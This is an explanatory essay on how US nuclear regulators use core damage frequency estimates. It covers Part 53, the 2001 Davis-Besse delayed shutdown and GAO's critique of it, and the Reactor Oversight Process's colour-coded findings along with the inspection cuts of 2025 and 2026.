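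Engineers can test parts of a PRA by running cooling systems in scale models, recording how often valves stick, and studying minor incidents for signs that a protection is weaker than the PRA assumes. Siu and colleagues describe an NRC programme that studies such incidents at operating plants and reports every year. A design's PRA also improves as the plant is planned and built. Under the eCFR rule, a company that wants to build a certified design must update the PRA for its site and for any departures from the design, and must have a maintained PRA by the time it first loads fuel.

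But tests of individual pieces cannot show that the list of sequences is complete, and at these levels completeness is the main uncertainty. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the analysts have missed something serious, and that if they have, the true CDF is 1 in 10,000. That possibility adds 1 in 10 million to the mean, two and a half times the lowest estimate. Few people would claim to be more than 99.9 percent sure that a model of an unbuilt reactor omits nothing important. An estimate of 4 in 100 million is best read as evidence that the accidents the analysts thought of are unlikely. It can help a designer find the weakest remaining protection, but it isn't a credible statement of how often the reactor will suffer core damage.

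### Part 53

Many companies now want to build reactors that differ from the large water-cooled plants for which the NRC wrote its rules. Some of these designs cool the core with gas or liquid metal. Others dissolve the fuel in molten salt, so the fuel is already liquid and "core damage" has no obvious meaning. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework that would suit any technology. The NRC published that framework, Part 53, in March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) notes that the agency finished more than a year before its legal deadline. The law firm briefing *Navigating Nuclear* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes Part 53 as a voluntary alternative to the existing licensing routes.

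One of the main disputes was how to treat risk figures. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) gives the history from the perspective of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours advanced reactors. White writes that for decades applicants and the NRC had used such figures to inform decisions but never as a formal requirement. From 2020, the NRC's staff proposed requiring applicants to show that a plant met the numerical limits on deaths in the 1986 safety goals, which until then had only been a guide.

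White's alliance and the industry's main lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, both objected. An applicant would in effect have needed a detailed PRA to prove that a plant met the limits, even if a simpler analysis could have shown that the plant was safe. White considers this too prescriptive for a framework that was supposed to set goals and leave the methods open. The staff kept the requirement in the draft they sent to the commissioners in March 2023, but the commissioners rejected it. Commissioner David Wright voted to let applicants define their own risk metric, which could be CDF, the limits on deaths or a new metric they could justify.

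The final text follows that approach. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, the applicant's risk analysis must include "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy objectives "acceptable to" the NRC, but the section gives no number. The eCFR also allows applicants to describe a PRA, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination of the two. In August 2026 the NRC was still asking for public comments, due by 21 September, on a draft guide to these objectives.

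Unlike Part 52, which requires applicants to report results, Part 53 requires them to meet an objective, so a risk figure has become a legal condition for a licence. However, the applicant can propose what to measure and the regulator can decide how low is low enough, so the two sides settle the threshold during the licensing process. Applicants must also meet separate requirements for defence in depth and for design-basis accidents, the set of accidents that a plant's safety equipment must be able to handle. Even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) wrote that the risk metric should not be the only one the NRC uses to evaluate safety. The alliance objected to the uncertainty and wanted the rule to make clear how an applicant could satisfy the requirement, so that each application would not turn into a negotiation.

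The opposite complaint is that the NRC is asking for too little. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has long argued that the agency should not relax its requirements for novel reactors before they have an operating record. A flexible metric makes this worry more serious. If each applicant can choose its own measure, outsiders will find it harder to compare designs, and the designs with the least operating experience will rely most on calculations that nobody can check against events. White's and Lyman's objections are partly compatible, because a detailed PRA for a reactor that has never run is expensive and weakly supported, which is a reason neither to require one nor to rely on one.

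### The 2026 overhaul

Part 53 arrived during a much larger revision. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and license reactors faster. In July 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported on the main proposal, which is 553 pages long. That proposal was still pending in late October, when the NRC finalized a narrower rule that lets applicants use test data from reactors built for the Energy and War departments. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026), a reprint of the agency's announcement, calls the narrower rule the first major change to reactor regulations under the order.

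Plant owners can make some changes without asking the NRC first if the change passes a list of tests. Two of the tests are that it must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions. When the NRC last rewrote this rule, in 1999, it did not let owners use PRA results to meet these two tests. One proposal in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let them do so by showing that the increases in CDF and in the frequency of large early releases were small.

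The NRC says this supplements the engineering rules and denies that it amounts to relicensing plants on a probabilistic basis. The change would have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins, and the other tests would still apply. The owner could use only a PRA that covers the change and that the NRC has accepted for an earlier purpose.

Still, an error would have different consequences under the proposal. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a small change in CDF supports an owner's request, and the NRC's reviewers can look for mistakes before they approve it. The proposal would instead use a small change in CDF to help establish that the owner need not make a request at all, so if the figure were too low, nobody outside the company would have to review the owner's change before it happened.

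The proposal would also sort the events that future applicants must analyse by how often they are likely to begin. Applicants could then drop some of the rarest as not credible, unless a specific regulation covers them. The NRC considered sorting by complete accident sequences but preferred initiating events, because sequences would typically require a full risk assessment, a burden it did not want to add. But a rare initiating event can still dominate the risk if the plant has little protection against it. In the small example plant, serious fires begin less than a tenth as often as losses of grid power, yet they contribute almost as much to CDF.

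The NRC is also narrowing one source of independent criticism. In November 2026 it announced a rule that focuses its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a statutory body of outside experts, on novel designs and safety-significant issues. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the aim is to meet the executive order's timetable while preserving expert review, and the committee's chairman supports the change. In the 1970s, a consultant to the committee raised the problem of shared failures in direct-current power supplies at plants that were not novel. The new rule still covers emerging safety issues, so the committee might still have been able to consider that problem under it. But a regulator that relies more on calculated figures has more need of people who are free to question how those figures were produced.

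## Davis-Besse, 2001: a risk estimate and a delayed shutdown

In late 2001 the NRC had to decide whether to order Davis-Besse, a running reactor in Ohio, to shut down. To help decide, it used Regulatory Guide 1.174, its guide for licence changes, which did not cover shutdown orders. NRC staff estimated the risk of letting the reactor run for seven more weeks, and the agency let it run. After shutting it down, the owner found that acid had eaten through almost the whole thickness of the steel lid that kept the cooling water in.

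### Cracked nozzles and a drafted order

The core at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The vessel's lid, called the head, is 18 feet across and 6 inches thick, and weighs 80 tons. Tubes called nozzles pass through it and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. The water contains boric acid, which helps to control the chain reaction but can corrode the head's carbon steel. A thin stainless steel lining covers the inside of the head, but its designers never meant it to hold the pressure.

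Engineers had known since the 1980s that the nickel alloy in the nozzles could crack. The NRC was not very worried, because the cracks grew slowly and ran along the nozzles. Then, in the spring of 2001, the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. A crack like that can cut a nozzle loose. The pressure would then shoot the nozzle out of the head, and water would escape through a hole 2 to 4 inches wide.

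In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles, which requires a shutdown, by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), the owners of all but two of the most vulnerable reactors planned to meet the deadline. One of the two was Davis-Besse, whose owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the reactor stopped for refuelling on 31 March 2002.

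The staff had good reasons to refuse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and three had cracks running around the nozzles. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had cracks and leaks too. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the vessel, so the plant was probably violating its licence. In mid-September the staff judged that it met only one of the guide's five principles, compliance with current regulations. They thought the estimated risk was close to unacceptable and very uncertain.

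The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down. It had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once before, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. At the end of November officials told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked if the company could do anything to persuade them not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605 to slow the cracking, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle came out. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order.

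One NRC official told GAO that these measures were "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The staff did think the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but later learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties. Some of the staff were uneasy about letting the plant run until February, but none of them told management that a nozzle was likely to come out.

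The plant shut down on 16 February 2002. On 27 February, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*, FirstEnergy reported cracks in three nozzles, roughly as NRC staff had predicted. On 7 March the company found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside one of them. Boric acid had eaten through the reactor head down to the lining, which had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost its cooling water, and only the emergency systems could have prevented a meltdown. In its *Root Cause Analysis Report*, FirstEnergy wrote that people at the plant had known the nozzles might crack, but that the damage to the head "had not been anticipated". The plant stayed shut for two years.

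### The calculation

NRC staff estimated that a cracked nozzle would come out and cause a loss of coolant 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. For the chance that core damage would follow, they used FirstEnergy's figure of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. Then:

Change in CDF = 0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

The increase in CDF was 54 in a million. The plant's normal CDF was between 40 and 66 in a million, so the cracked nozzles roughly doubled the risk while it ran with them. The increase was also more than five times the guide's upper limit of 10 in a million, above which the NRC does not normally allow a change.

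The staff then multiplied the result by the fraction of a year that the plant would run past the deadline. The table shows the same calculation for other periods.

| Extra operation | Fraction of a year | Result, per million | Below the upper line of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full year | 1 | 54 | No |
| To 31 March, FirstEnergy's first proposal | 0.25 | 13 | No |
| To 16 February | 0.13 | 7 | Yes |
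| To 16 February, as the NRC rounded it | 0.10 | 5 | Yes |

The last two rows should agree, since they cover the same seven weeks. In a footnote, GAO explains that the staff took seven weeks as one-tenth of a year, which gives 5.4 in a million, and then lowered this to 5 "to account for uncertainties". Both steps made the risk look smaller, and the second makes little sense, because uncertainty is a reason to report a range or a higher mean. These steps did not change the outcome, as 7 in a million is also below the upper line. The choice of date mattered more, because by this method FirstEnergy's original date would have failed and the compromise date passed. GAO reports no evidence that anyone chose the compromise date for that reason.

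### A rate or a probability

GAO concluded that the estimate exceeded the level of risk that the NRC generally accepts. The NRC (2004) replied that this was wrong. It called the full-year figure an "intermediate step", because nobody had ever considered letting the plant run for a year. The staff still had to multiply that figure by the fraction of a year being considered, which was seven weeks. Without that step, the estimated risk would be the same for seven weeks as for twelve months.

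GAO objected that 5 in a million is the probability of an accident during the seven weeks, while the guide's thresholds are frequencies. Running the reactor for less time lowers the probability of an accident but not its frequency. Similarly, someone who drives at 100 miles an hour for six minutes covers only ten miles, but their speed is still 100 miles an hour. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, suspected that some NRC staff had confused the two.

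The NRC was right that duration matters, but it had written the guide for lasting changes. When staff average a temporary risk over a year, almost any risk passes if it is brief enough. A fault that raised CDF to 1 in 100 per year could last almost nine hours before the average crossed the upper line. The NRC had a stricter guideline for some short-lived risks, 0.5 in a million, and GAO pointed out that the Davis-Besse figure was ten times higher. The NRC answered that this guideline applied only to equipment temporarily out of service. So neither guideline was meant for this decision, and the result depended on which one the staff used.

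The two sides also disagreed about which figure the NRC's managers had relied on. GAO obtained the estimate that staff gave the managers in late November 2001, which was 54 in a million per year. The NRC's written evaluation, dated December 2002, gives the figure of 5 in a million, but as an increase in probability. GAO saw no evidence that anyone had estimated a frequency of 5 in a million per year until February 2004, after its consultants had challenged the higher figure.

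### What the estimate left out

The estimate covered only accidents in which a crack runs around a nozzle and the nozzle comes out. It left out corrosion of the head. Staff knew that coolant was leaking somewhere in the plant, but they expected it to flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals. It had done so at the six sister plants, but at Davis-Besse, deposits from earlier leaks had caked onto the head, and the acid underneath could stay wet.

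GAO's consultants thought the staff should have expected this. French plants had dealt with the same problem in the 1990s, and an industry study in 1987 had found that concentrated boric acid could corrode up to 4 inches of steel a year. NRC staff had concluded in a December 1994 internal memo that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head. They set the problem aside because some analyses suggested that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. FirstEnergy later concluded that the nozzle beside the cavity had probably leaked for six to eight years.

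The estimate depended on information from FirstEnergy. The company supplied the 1 in 370 figure and some of the information behind the 1 in 50 figure. It also told the NRC what condition the head was in, and the staff understood that workers had tried to clean it during earlier shutdowns. The NRC wrote in its reply that any risk assessment assumes "complete and accurate information from the licensee", which federal regulations require. An internal NRC task force found that FirstEnergy's answers in 2001 did not match later findings, and that with the right information the NRC might have discovered the damage a few months earlier. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution, and admitted that the government could prove FirstEnergy employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

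GAO did not think this excused the regulator. NRC inspectors knew that boric acid kept clogging the plant's radiation monitors and air coolers, and that there were rust particles inside the containment building. A FirstEnergy official said the company had given photographs of the head to the NRC's resident inspector. The inspector did not specifically recall them but had no reason to doubt the official's account. The inspectors didn't realize what these signs meant, and none of them affected the calculation.

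The staff also reported a point estimate with no range. The consultants thought a proper uncertainty analysis would have produced a range too wide for the estimate to be of much use.

### The later analysis

An NRC programme estimates how close past incidents came to core damage. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) concluded that the faults at Davis-Besse had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000 over the year before FirstEnergy found the cavity. The programme classes anything at or above 1 in 1,000 as a significant precursor.

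Comparing 6 in 1,000 with 5 in a million, a 1,200-fold difference, is unfair to the NRC because the later figure covers a whole year and includes two faults that FirstEnergy discovered only after the shutdown. Loose paint and other debris could have blocked the sump, the pit from which the emergency pumps draw water after a leak, and debris in that water could also have wrecked some of the pumps. The analysts also ran narrower cases, which allow a better comparison.

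| Faults included | Period | 2001 estimate, per million | Later best estimate, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozzle comes out | Six or seven weeks | 5 | 6 |
| Nozzle comes out | One year | 54 | 50 |
| Nozzle comes out or corroded head fails | One year | None | 600 |
| The same, with sump and pump faults | One year | None | 6,000 |

The 2001 figure for the accident the staff had in mind is close to the later estimate, but partly by luck, because two differences offset each other. The later analysts halved the frequency of a nozzle coming out, to 0.01 a year. To get almost the same final figure, they must have put the chance of core damage afterwards at about 1 in 200, nearly twice FirstEnergy's figure.

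Including the corroded head makes the one-year risk about 12 times higher, or between 8 and 40 times under the analysts' other assumptions. So the 2001 estimate was far too low mainly because it omitted an accident in which the corroded head failed, and more careful analysis of the nozzles would not have fixed that.

The last row shows that faults can be much worse in combination. With a sound head, the sump and pump faults would each have added only a few in a million to the risk, because the plant needs the sump only after a serious leak. The corroded head made such a leak much more likely. The combined risk was ten times that of the corroded head alone, though partly because the analysts had also become more pessimistic about sumps in general.

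The 6 in 1,000 figure is also rough. It relies on experts' judgments about how the cavity grew, and the analysts did not calculate an uncertainty distribution for it. Their plausible cases ranged from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. For the sump's chance of failure, they took the geometric mean of a low and a high estimate, the procedure that the Lewis review had ridiculed in 1978. But their two estimates differed by at most a factor of ten, rather than the factor of a million in the Lewis review, and they also ran the model with each estimate.

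### Whether the number decided

The NRC's main defence was that risk had been only one of several factors. In its reply, the NRC summarized how its December 2002 evaluation had applied the guide's principles. According to this summary, the plant complied with the regulations because FirstEnergy's inspections had followed the relevant engineering code. It had defence in depth because all three barriers against a release of radiation were "intact and reliable", and a sufficient safety margin because even the largest cracks at other plants had left the nozzles far from breaking. The increase in risk was within the guidelines, and monitoring was irrelevant because the decision would apply for only six weeks.

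The NRC added that its metal-fracture specialists had given more weight to the remaining strength of the nozzles than to the risk estimate. It considered this mix of evidence a strength. It also said that its existing guidance was sufficient for the vast majority of shutdown decisions, and that senior managers should make the rest after consulting the experts. If the plant had shut down on 31 December, FirstEnergy would have found the same corrosion.

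That last point is fair, since the acid had been corroding the metal for years and the delay added only seven weeks. GAO wrote that, given what the NRC knew at the time, it did not necessarily question the decision. But the evaluation is weak evidence of how the NRC reached that decision, because the agency wrote it a year later, after its own task force had complained that no written explanation existed. By then, the NRC knew that one of the three "intact" barriers had corroded down to its lining. In September 2001 the staff had found that the plant failed on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring, and GAO could find no record of why FirstEnergy's offer changed that finding. The NRC also kept no record of the meeting at which it agreed to the delay.

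The officials remember the decision differently. Some told GAO they had accepted the February date largely because of the risk estimate. One said he had ignored the estimate, but that many of the staff had probably relied on it. Another had wanted the shutdown order because the data on cracking were too thin to support a good estimate. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute it. GAO's consultants thought the estimate had played an important role, but that nobody would ever know how large a role.

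The risk estimate looks more like a justification for the decision than the reason for it. The figure that managers saw in late November was five times the threshold, and following it would have meant shutting the plant down. The estimate supported a delay only after it was scaled. Still, some officials said it had persuaded them, and without it the order might have gone ahead. Officially the estimate was an input, but nobody had specified how much weight it should carry. GAO noted that under such a process a risk estimate could play no part in a decision, play some part, or be its only basis.

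The NRC also banned leakage through the vessel, a rule that needed no probabilities. This rule addressed the real danger more directly than the risk estimate did, because the leak caused the corrosion. According to GAO, officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak before they could order a shutdown, and the only way to get it was to shut the plant down and look. The NRC replied that a weak legal case was not why it had dropped the order. The plant stayed open despite the staff's strong grounds for expecting a leak, partly because of a point estimate with no range.

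### Guidance after Davis-Besse

GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, including how much weight to give each factor, and that it tell its decision-makers about the uncertainties in risk estimates. The NRC rejected the idea of specific shutdown guidance in May 2004, but released some in September 2005 as LIC-504, *Integrated Risk-Informed Decision Making Process for Emergent Issues*. The 2020 revision presents the procedure as part of the NRC staff's answer to GAO.

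LIC-504 largely resolves the argument about rates and probabilities. Staff look at a plant's CDF while the problem lasts to decide whether it needs immediate action, and they treat a value of about 1 in 1,000 per year or more as a warning sign. They can then use the probability that builds up over time for later decisions, such as how long the owner may take to fix the problem. At Davis-Besse, this would have meant using the full-year rate to decide whether to shut the plant down, and the scaled figure only to decide how long it could wait.

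However, even with the nozzle risk added, the staff's figures put the total CDF at about 1 in 10,000 per year, a tenth of the warning level, so the number alone would not have stopped the plant under the new procedure either. Staff must therefore also consider whether the plant has lost much of its defence in depth or safety margin, and look for equipment that the PRA does not model adequately. The procedure also warns managers about favouring the status quo and seeking evidence that confirms what they already think. Staff have one month to document why a plant does or does not need immediate action.

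The NRC did not adopt the weights that GAO had asked for. It says the inputs to these decisions can be too different to combine by a formal method, so LIC-504 concentrates on recording what each one contributed. This is probably the better choice, because fixed weights would also have missed the corrosion, which nobody had included in any of the inputs. But a written record only makes it easier to see afterwards how managers used a number, and does not stop them from choosing the number that suits them.

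Since February 2003 the NRC has also required owners to examine their reactor heads much more thoroughly, which makes another cavity like this one unlikely. Its task force had asked for a broader evaluation of how well risk models cover the slow decay of parts such as reactor vessels. When GAO reported in May 2004, the NRC had postponed that work indefinitely for lack of resources.

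## Core damage frequency as a trigger for inspections

When an inspector finds that something has gone wrong at a plant, analysts calculate the resulting change in CDF, and the result helps determine how much extra inspection the plant gets. The calculation is similar to the one they do before the NRC decides whether to allow a change that a plant's owner has planned. This use of CDF is part of the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced in April 2000. Under the previous system, the agency graded each plant in a few broad categories. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), many people thought those grades were inconsistent, highly subjective and poorly explained.

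### From a finding to a colour

The NRC stations at least two inspectors at every American nuclear plant and sends specialists from its regional offices. When inspectors find a problem, they first ask whether poor work by the owner caused it. If a bad maintenance procedure breaks a pump, the procedure can be a finding, but the broken pump alone is not. Inspectors set aside minor problems, and they can give others the lowest rating by answering a list of screening questions, without calculating anything.

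The remaining findings get a closer look. Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), analysts estimate the plant's CDF with the fault and subtract its normal CDF. They also allow for how long the fault lasted. Suppose a bad procedure leaves the steam-driven pump in the small example plant unable to start. Its failure probability rises from 0.1 to 1, so:

Increase in CDF while the fault lasts = 0.05 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.00045 per year

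If the pump was out of action for 30 days, the analyst multiplies this figure by 30/365 and gets 37 in a million. Three days would give about 4 in a million, and 90 days would give 111 in a million. NRC staff used similar scaling at Davis-Besse to support leaving a reactor running. The scaling is easier to defend here because the fault is over and the staff want to know how much risk it added.

The NRC then assigns one of four colours.

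| Colour | Change in CDF, per million reactor-years | Added inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 or less | None |
| White | More than 1, up to 10 | Inspectors review the owner's analysis of the cause |
| Yellow | More than 10, up to 100 | The same review, plus the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends |
| Red | More than 100 | A broad inspection of the plant, including its safety culture |

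So the broken pump is rated White after 3 days, Yellow after 30 and Red after 90. A second scale covers large early releases, and each of its boundaries is ten times lower.

Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), two Yellows have the same effect as one Red. The owner must then explain its plans to the commissioners, normally within six months. The NRC keeps the plant under closer oversight until inspectors confirm that the owner has done what it promised. The NRC can order a shutdown if performance becomes unacceptable, but a Red finding doesn't close the plant by itself.

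The boundary between White and Yellow is the same 1 in 100,000 that the NRC uses as its upper line for planned changes. The NRC would normally refuse an owner's request to raise CDF by 1.5 in 100,000, but if the owner raised it that much by mistake, the NRC would respond with more inspection.

A colour other than Green is provisional at first. A panel of NRC managers reviews it. The owner can respond in writing or at a public conference, and can appeal against the final decision. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem. Findings about security, emergency planning and radiation protection also get colours, but the NRC often uses other criteria for them because a PRA of the reactor doesn't cover them.

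### Choosing a team after an incident

Analysts rate a finding by how much it added to the risk from all the events that might have happened. After an incident, the NRC instead uses the conditional core damage probability, which is the probability that the core would have been damaged, given the event that occurred and the condition of the plant's equipment at the time.

If the example plant loses its grid connection, the 0.05 yearly frequency drops out of the calculation. What remains is the chance that the generators and the steam-driven pump both fail:

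Conditional core damage probability = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

If workers had taken the pump apart for maintenance that day, the figure would be 0.01. Both figures are high because the imaginary plant has only two protections.

The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) uses a scale of core damage probability that runs from below 1 in a million to above 1 in 1,000. As the probability rises, the recommended response goes from no extra inspection to a special inspection, then an augmented inspection team, and finally an incident investigation team. The ranges for these responses overlap so that managers can consider uncertainty and other evidence. At 1 in 100,000 or more, a regional office must consult headquarters.

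Some events, such as exceeding a safety limit in the plant's licence, justify considering an inspection team regardless of the estimated risk. If the staff cannot quantify the risk, they rely on criteria like this and on what they know about the event. The two systems can also produce very different results for the same event. A storm that cuts off grid power could bring in a large team without leading to any finding, because the owner did nothing wrong.

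The NRC's inspector general audited these decisions and recommended more openness. The agency agreed to publish those that contain no sensitive information and to give its staff worked examples, according to its *Change Notice 23-036* (2023).

### A disputed flood

In October 2010 the NRC issued a Yellow finding to Fort Calhoun, a plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska. In a very high flood, workers were supposed to stack sandbags on top of steel floodgates, and the NRC concluded that this would not work. The owner, Omaha Public Power District, disputed the assessment but later strengthened the defences. The following summer the Missouri surrounded the plant for weeks. The reactor had already shut down for refuelling, and the water stayed several feet below the level the sandbags were meant to hold back.

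In a case like this, the colour depends heavily on how often the river rises that high. The next table uses invented numbers to show how an owner and a regulator can reach different colours for the same fault. It assumes the fault lasts a full year. The third column shows how much the fault adds to the chance of core damage in a flood.

| Assumptions | Flood frequency per year | Added chance of core damage in a flood | Change in CDF, per million | Colour |
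|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's | 1 in 2,000 | 4 in 100 | 20 | Yellow |
| Owner's flood frequency, regulator's view of the plant | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 100 | 4 | White |
| Owner's for both | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 | Green |

In the last row, the owner also assumes that workers would probably improvise a way to pump water into the core, which is plausible but hard to check without an actual flood.

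The river's flood record cannot settle the argument either. By the 3/N rule, a century without such a flood rules out only frequencies above about 3 in 100 per year, which is 60 times the regulator's figure. Both sides have to extrapolate from smaller floods, and reasonable methods can easily give estimates that differ by a factor of five. The sandbags would be equally useless in all three rows of the table, but the owner faces two levels of extra inspection in the first row and none in the last.

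How long a fault lasted can be just as uncertain. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, reported in 2011 that a cooling valve at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had failed to open in October 2010. The valve was last known to work in March 2009, about 19 months earlier. The NRC rated its finding on the valve Red.

### How consistent the ratings are

One way to test the models is to compare near-identical plants. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared several pairs soon after the new process began. He found in *Failing the Grade* (2000) that some events at Callaway in Missouri had a calculated chance of leading to core damage 10 to 20 times higher than the same events at Wolf Creek in Kansas, although the two plants share a standardized design. Watts Bar and Sequoyah in Tennessee also share a design, as well as an owner.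 Watts Bar's calculated accident risk was at first about 13 times higher than Sequoyah's, but only twice as high after some recalculation.

Some of these differences may be real, since plants with the same design can have different equipment, procedures and surroundings. But recalculation removed most of a 13-fold gap, which suggests that much of the gap came from the analysts. Each of the middle colours covers only a factor of ten, so a fault rated at 0.8 in a million would be Green at one plant but White or Yellow at a plant of the same design whose model gave results 10 to 20 times higher.

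Lochbaum blamed this on the lack of minimum standards for owners' calculations. His evidence is old because it comes from studies that owners did in the 1990s. The NRC also has its own models of individual plants, so it doesn't have to take an owner's result on trust. But the flood example shows that two people can use the same model and still disagree about the colour.

In 2000, GAO surveyed NRC staff about the shift to risk-informed regulation, and 60 percent of respondents expected it to reduce safety margins, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Their answers are weak evidence of how the inspection process turned out, because the process was new and they were predicting the effects of the whole approach.

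Later evidence points to a different weakness, inconsistency in Green findings. NRC regions used to differ widely in how many they issued, and the gap peaked in 2013. Training and new guidance narrowed it, but the NRC staff wrote in 2026 that the questions used to separate minor problems from Green findings were still open to subjective interpretation. Surveys and evaluations between 2015 and 2023 had repeatedly raised the same concern. The staff considered the higher colours more consistent because they have risk-informed thresholds and get more review.

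This supports the case for using numbers. Inspectors disagreed most where they relied on judgment, and with a shared calculation they at least have to say which assumption they disagree about. Owners can also predict how the NRC will respond to each colour, since its top staff manager must approve any departure from the standard response and tell the commissioners. And a PRA can direct inspectors to hazards they might otherwise neglect. When the staff looked for inspections to cut in 2026, they kept a comprehensive fire inspection because PRAs showed that fires contribute heavily to CDF. In *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, the Union of Concerned Scientists judged the process better than the one it replaced, despite the group's criticism of the risk models.

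Inspectors' ratings can agree perfectly and still be inaccurate, for example if every inspector uses a flood frequency that is ten times too low.

### When a low number stops the questions

A plant's owner has a strong reason to find a mistake that makes a rating too high, but no reason to complain about a rating that is too low. The owner can contest a high rating at a conference and on appeal. NRC staff who disagree with an early screening can take it to an internal board, but the process gives no similar appeal to people who live near the plant.

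Most ratings are low. The Center for Public Integrity counted hundreds of safety citations in the year to June 2011, and all but 13 were Green. One Green citation went to the South Texas Project, where a worker had found that 26 switches were missing from the list of equipment to test. Operators would need those switches to shut the reactors down from outside the control room, for example during a fire. The reactors had been running since the late 1980s, and there was no readily accessible record of when anyone had last tested the switches.

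The green rating may have been correct, since operators would rarely need the switches and most of them may have worked. But the rating depended on assumptions about equipment that nobody had been checking. It also meant that the NRC had no reason to carry out an extra inspection to find out what else was missing from the list.

The NRC also lets inspectors drop a problem before they establish whether the owner broke a requirement, provided that the rules are ambiguous, finding the answer would take a lot of work, and the problem would be of very low significance even if it were real. This is a sensible way to save effort unless the first guess about significance is wrong, in which case the inspectors have skipped the work that might have corrected it.

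A mistaken Green still does less damage than a mistaken approval. The owner must correct the violation whatever its colour, and the NRC runs a baseline inspection programme at every plant, including those with only Greens. An underestimate therefore delays further scrutiny but doesn't end it. This protection depends on the baseline programme being large enough to find what the risk estimates missed.

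### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The NRC has reduced that programme. In July 2025 it told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of the average. In February 2026 the staff proposed further changes. Together with the earlier ones, these would cut direct inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38 percent, from about 2,000 hours a year. The staff also recommended cutting security inspections by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

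The commissioners approved the main plan in March with changes (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026), so the final cut may not be exactly 38 percent. They kept a team inspection of how owners find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to merge into other work, but the team will be smaller and come every three years. They cut engineering inspections from an average of 280 hours a year to 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year. The staff had proposed 175 hours a year. The separate flood protection procedure will also end, and its contents will move into inspections of bad weather preparations and equipment.

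The staff justified the cuts with 25 years of data. Events that the NRC classes as accident precursors had fallen by about 60 percent, and emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. The average number of findings above Green per year had been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than in the previous 15 years. The shutdown figure is the most convincing because shutdowns are easy to count and the count doesn't depend on a risk model. The fall in findings is harder to interpret. The staff attributed much of it to plant modifications that had made a given equipment failure less risky, but some of it came from changes to the security thresholds.

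The number of findings also depends on how hard inspectors look. Green findings reached their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and then rose again. The staff knew this and gave Green findings less weight. But the problem will return after the cuts, because a smaller programme can produce fewer findings even if the plants are no safer, and the lower count will look like an improvement.

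The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) suggests that some routine inspections found little. Of the 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024, about 65 percent came to light when equipment failed, when inspectors followed up an event or an owner's report, or when resident inspectors made one type of annual check. The rest came from inspections of security, emergency planning and radiation protection. Other routine inspections may not have been worth the effort, but they may also have kept owners careful or missed problems, and the count alone can't show which.

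Until 2026, three White findings in one area of performance brought the same response as a Yellow. In January 2026, the commissioners also decided that Whites would no longer add up in this way, and that a White would not count towards a plant's level of oversight if the owner had found the problem itself (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Inspectors still check that the owner has fixed the problem.

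The second change gives owners a reason to look for their own faults, which is valuable when the NRC is inspecting less. The staff estimated that owners had found about 20 percent of recent Whites. The first change is harder to defend on risk grounds. Three unrelated faults that each add 9 in a million to core damage frequency add 27 in a million together, and they can add much more if they weaken the same protection. The staff answered that no plant had reached the higher level through accumulated Whites since 2015, but that also means removing the old rule saved very little.

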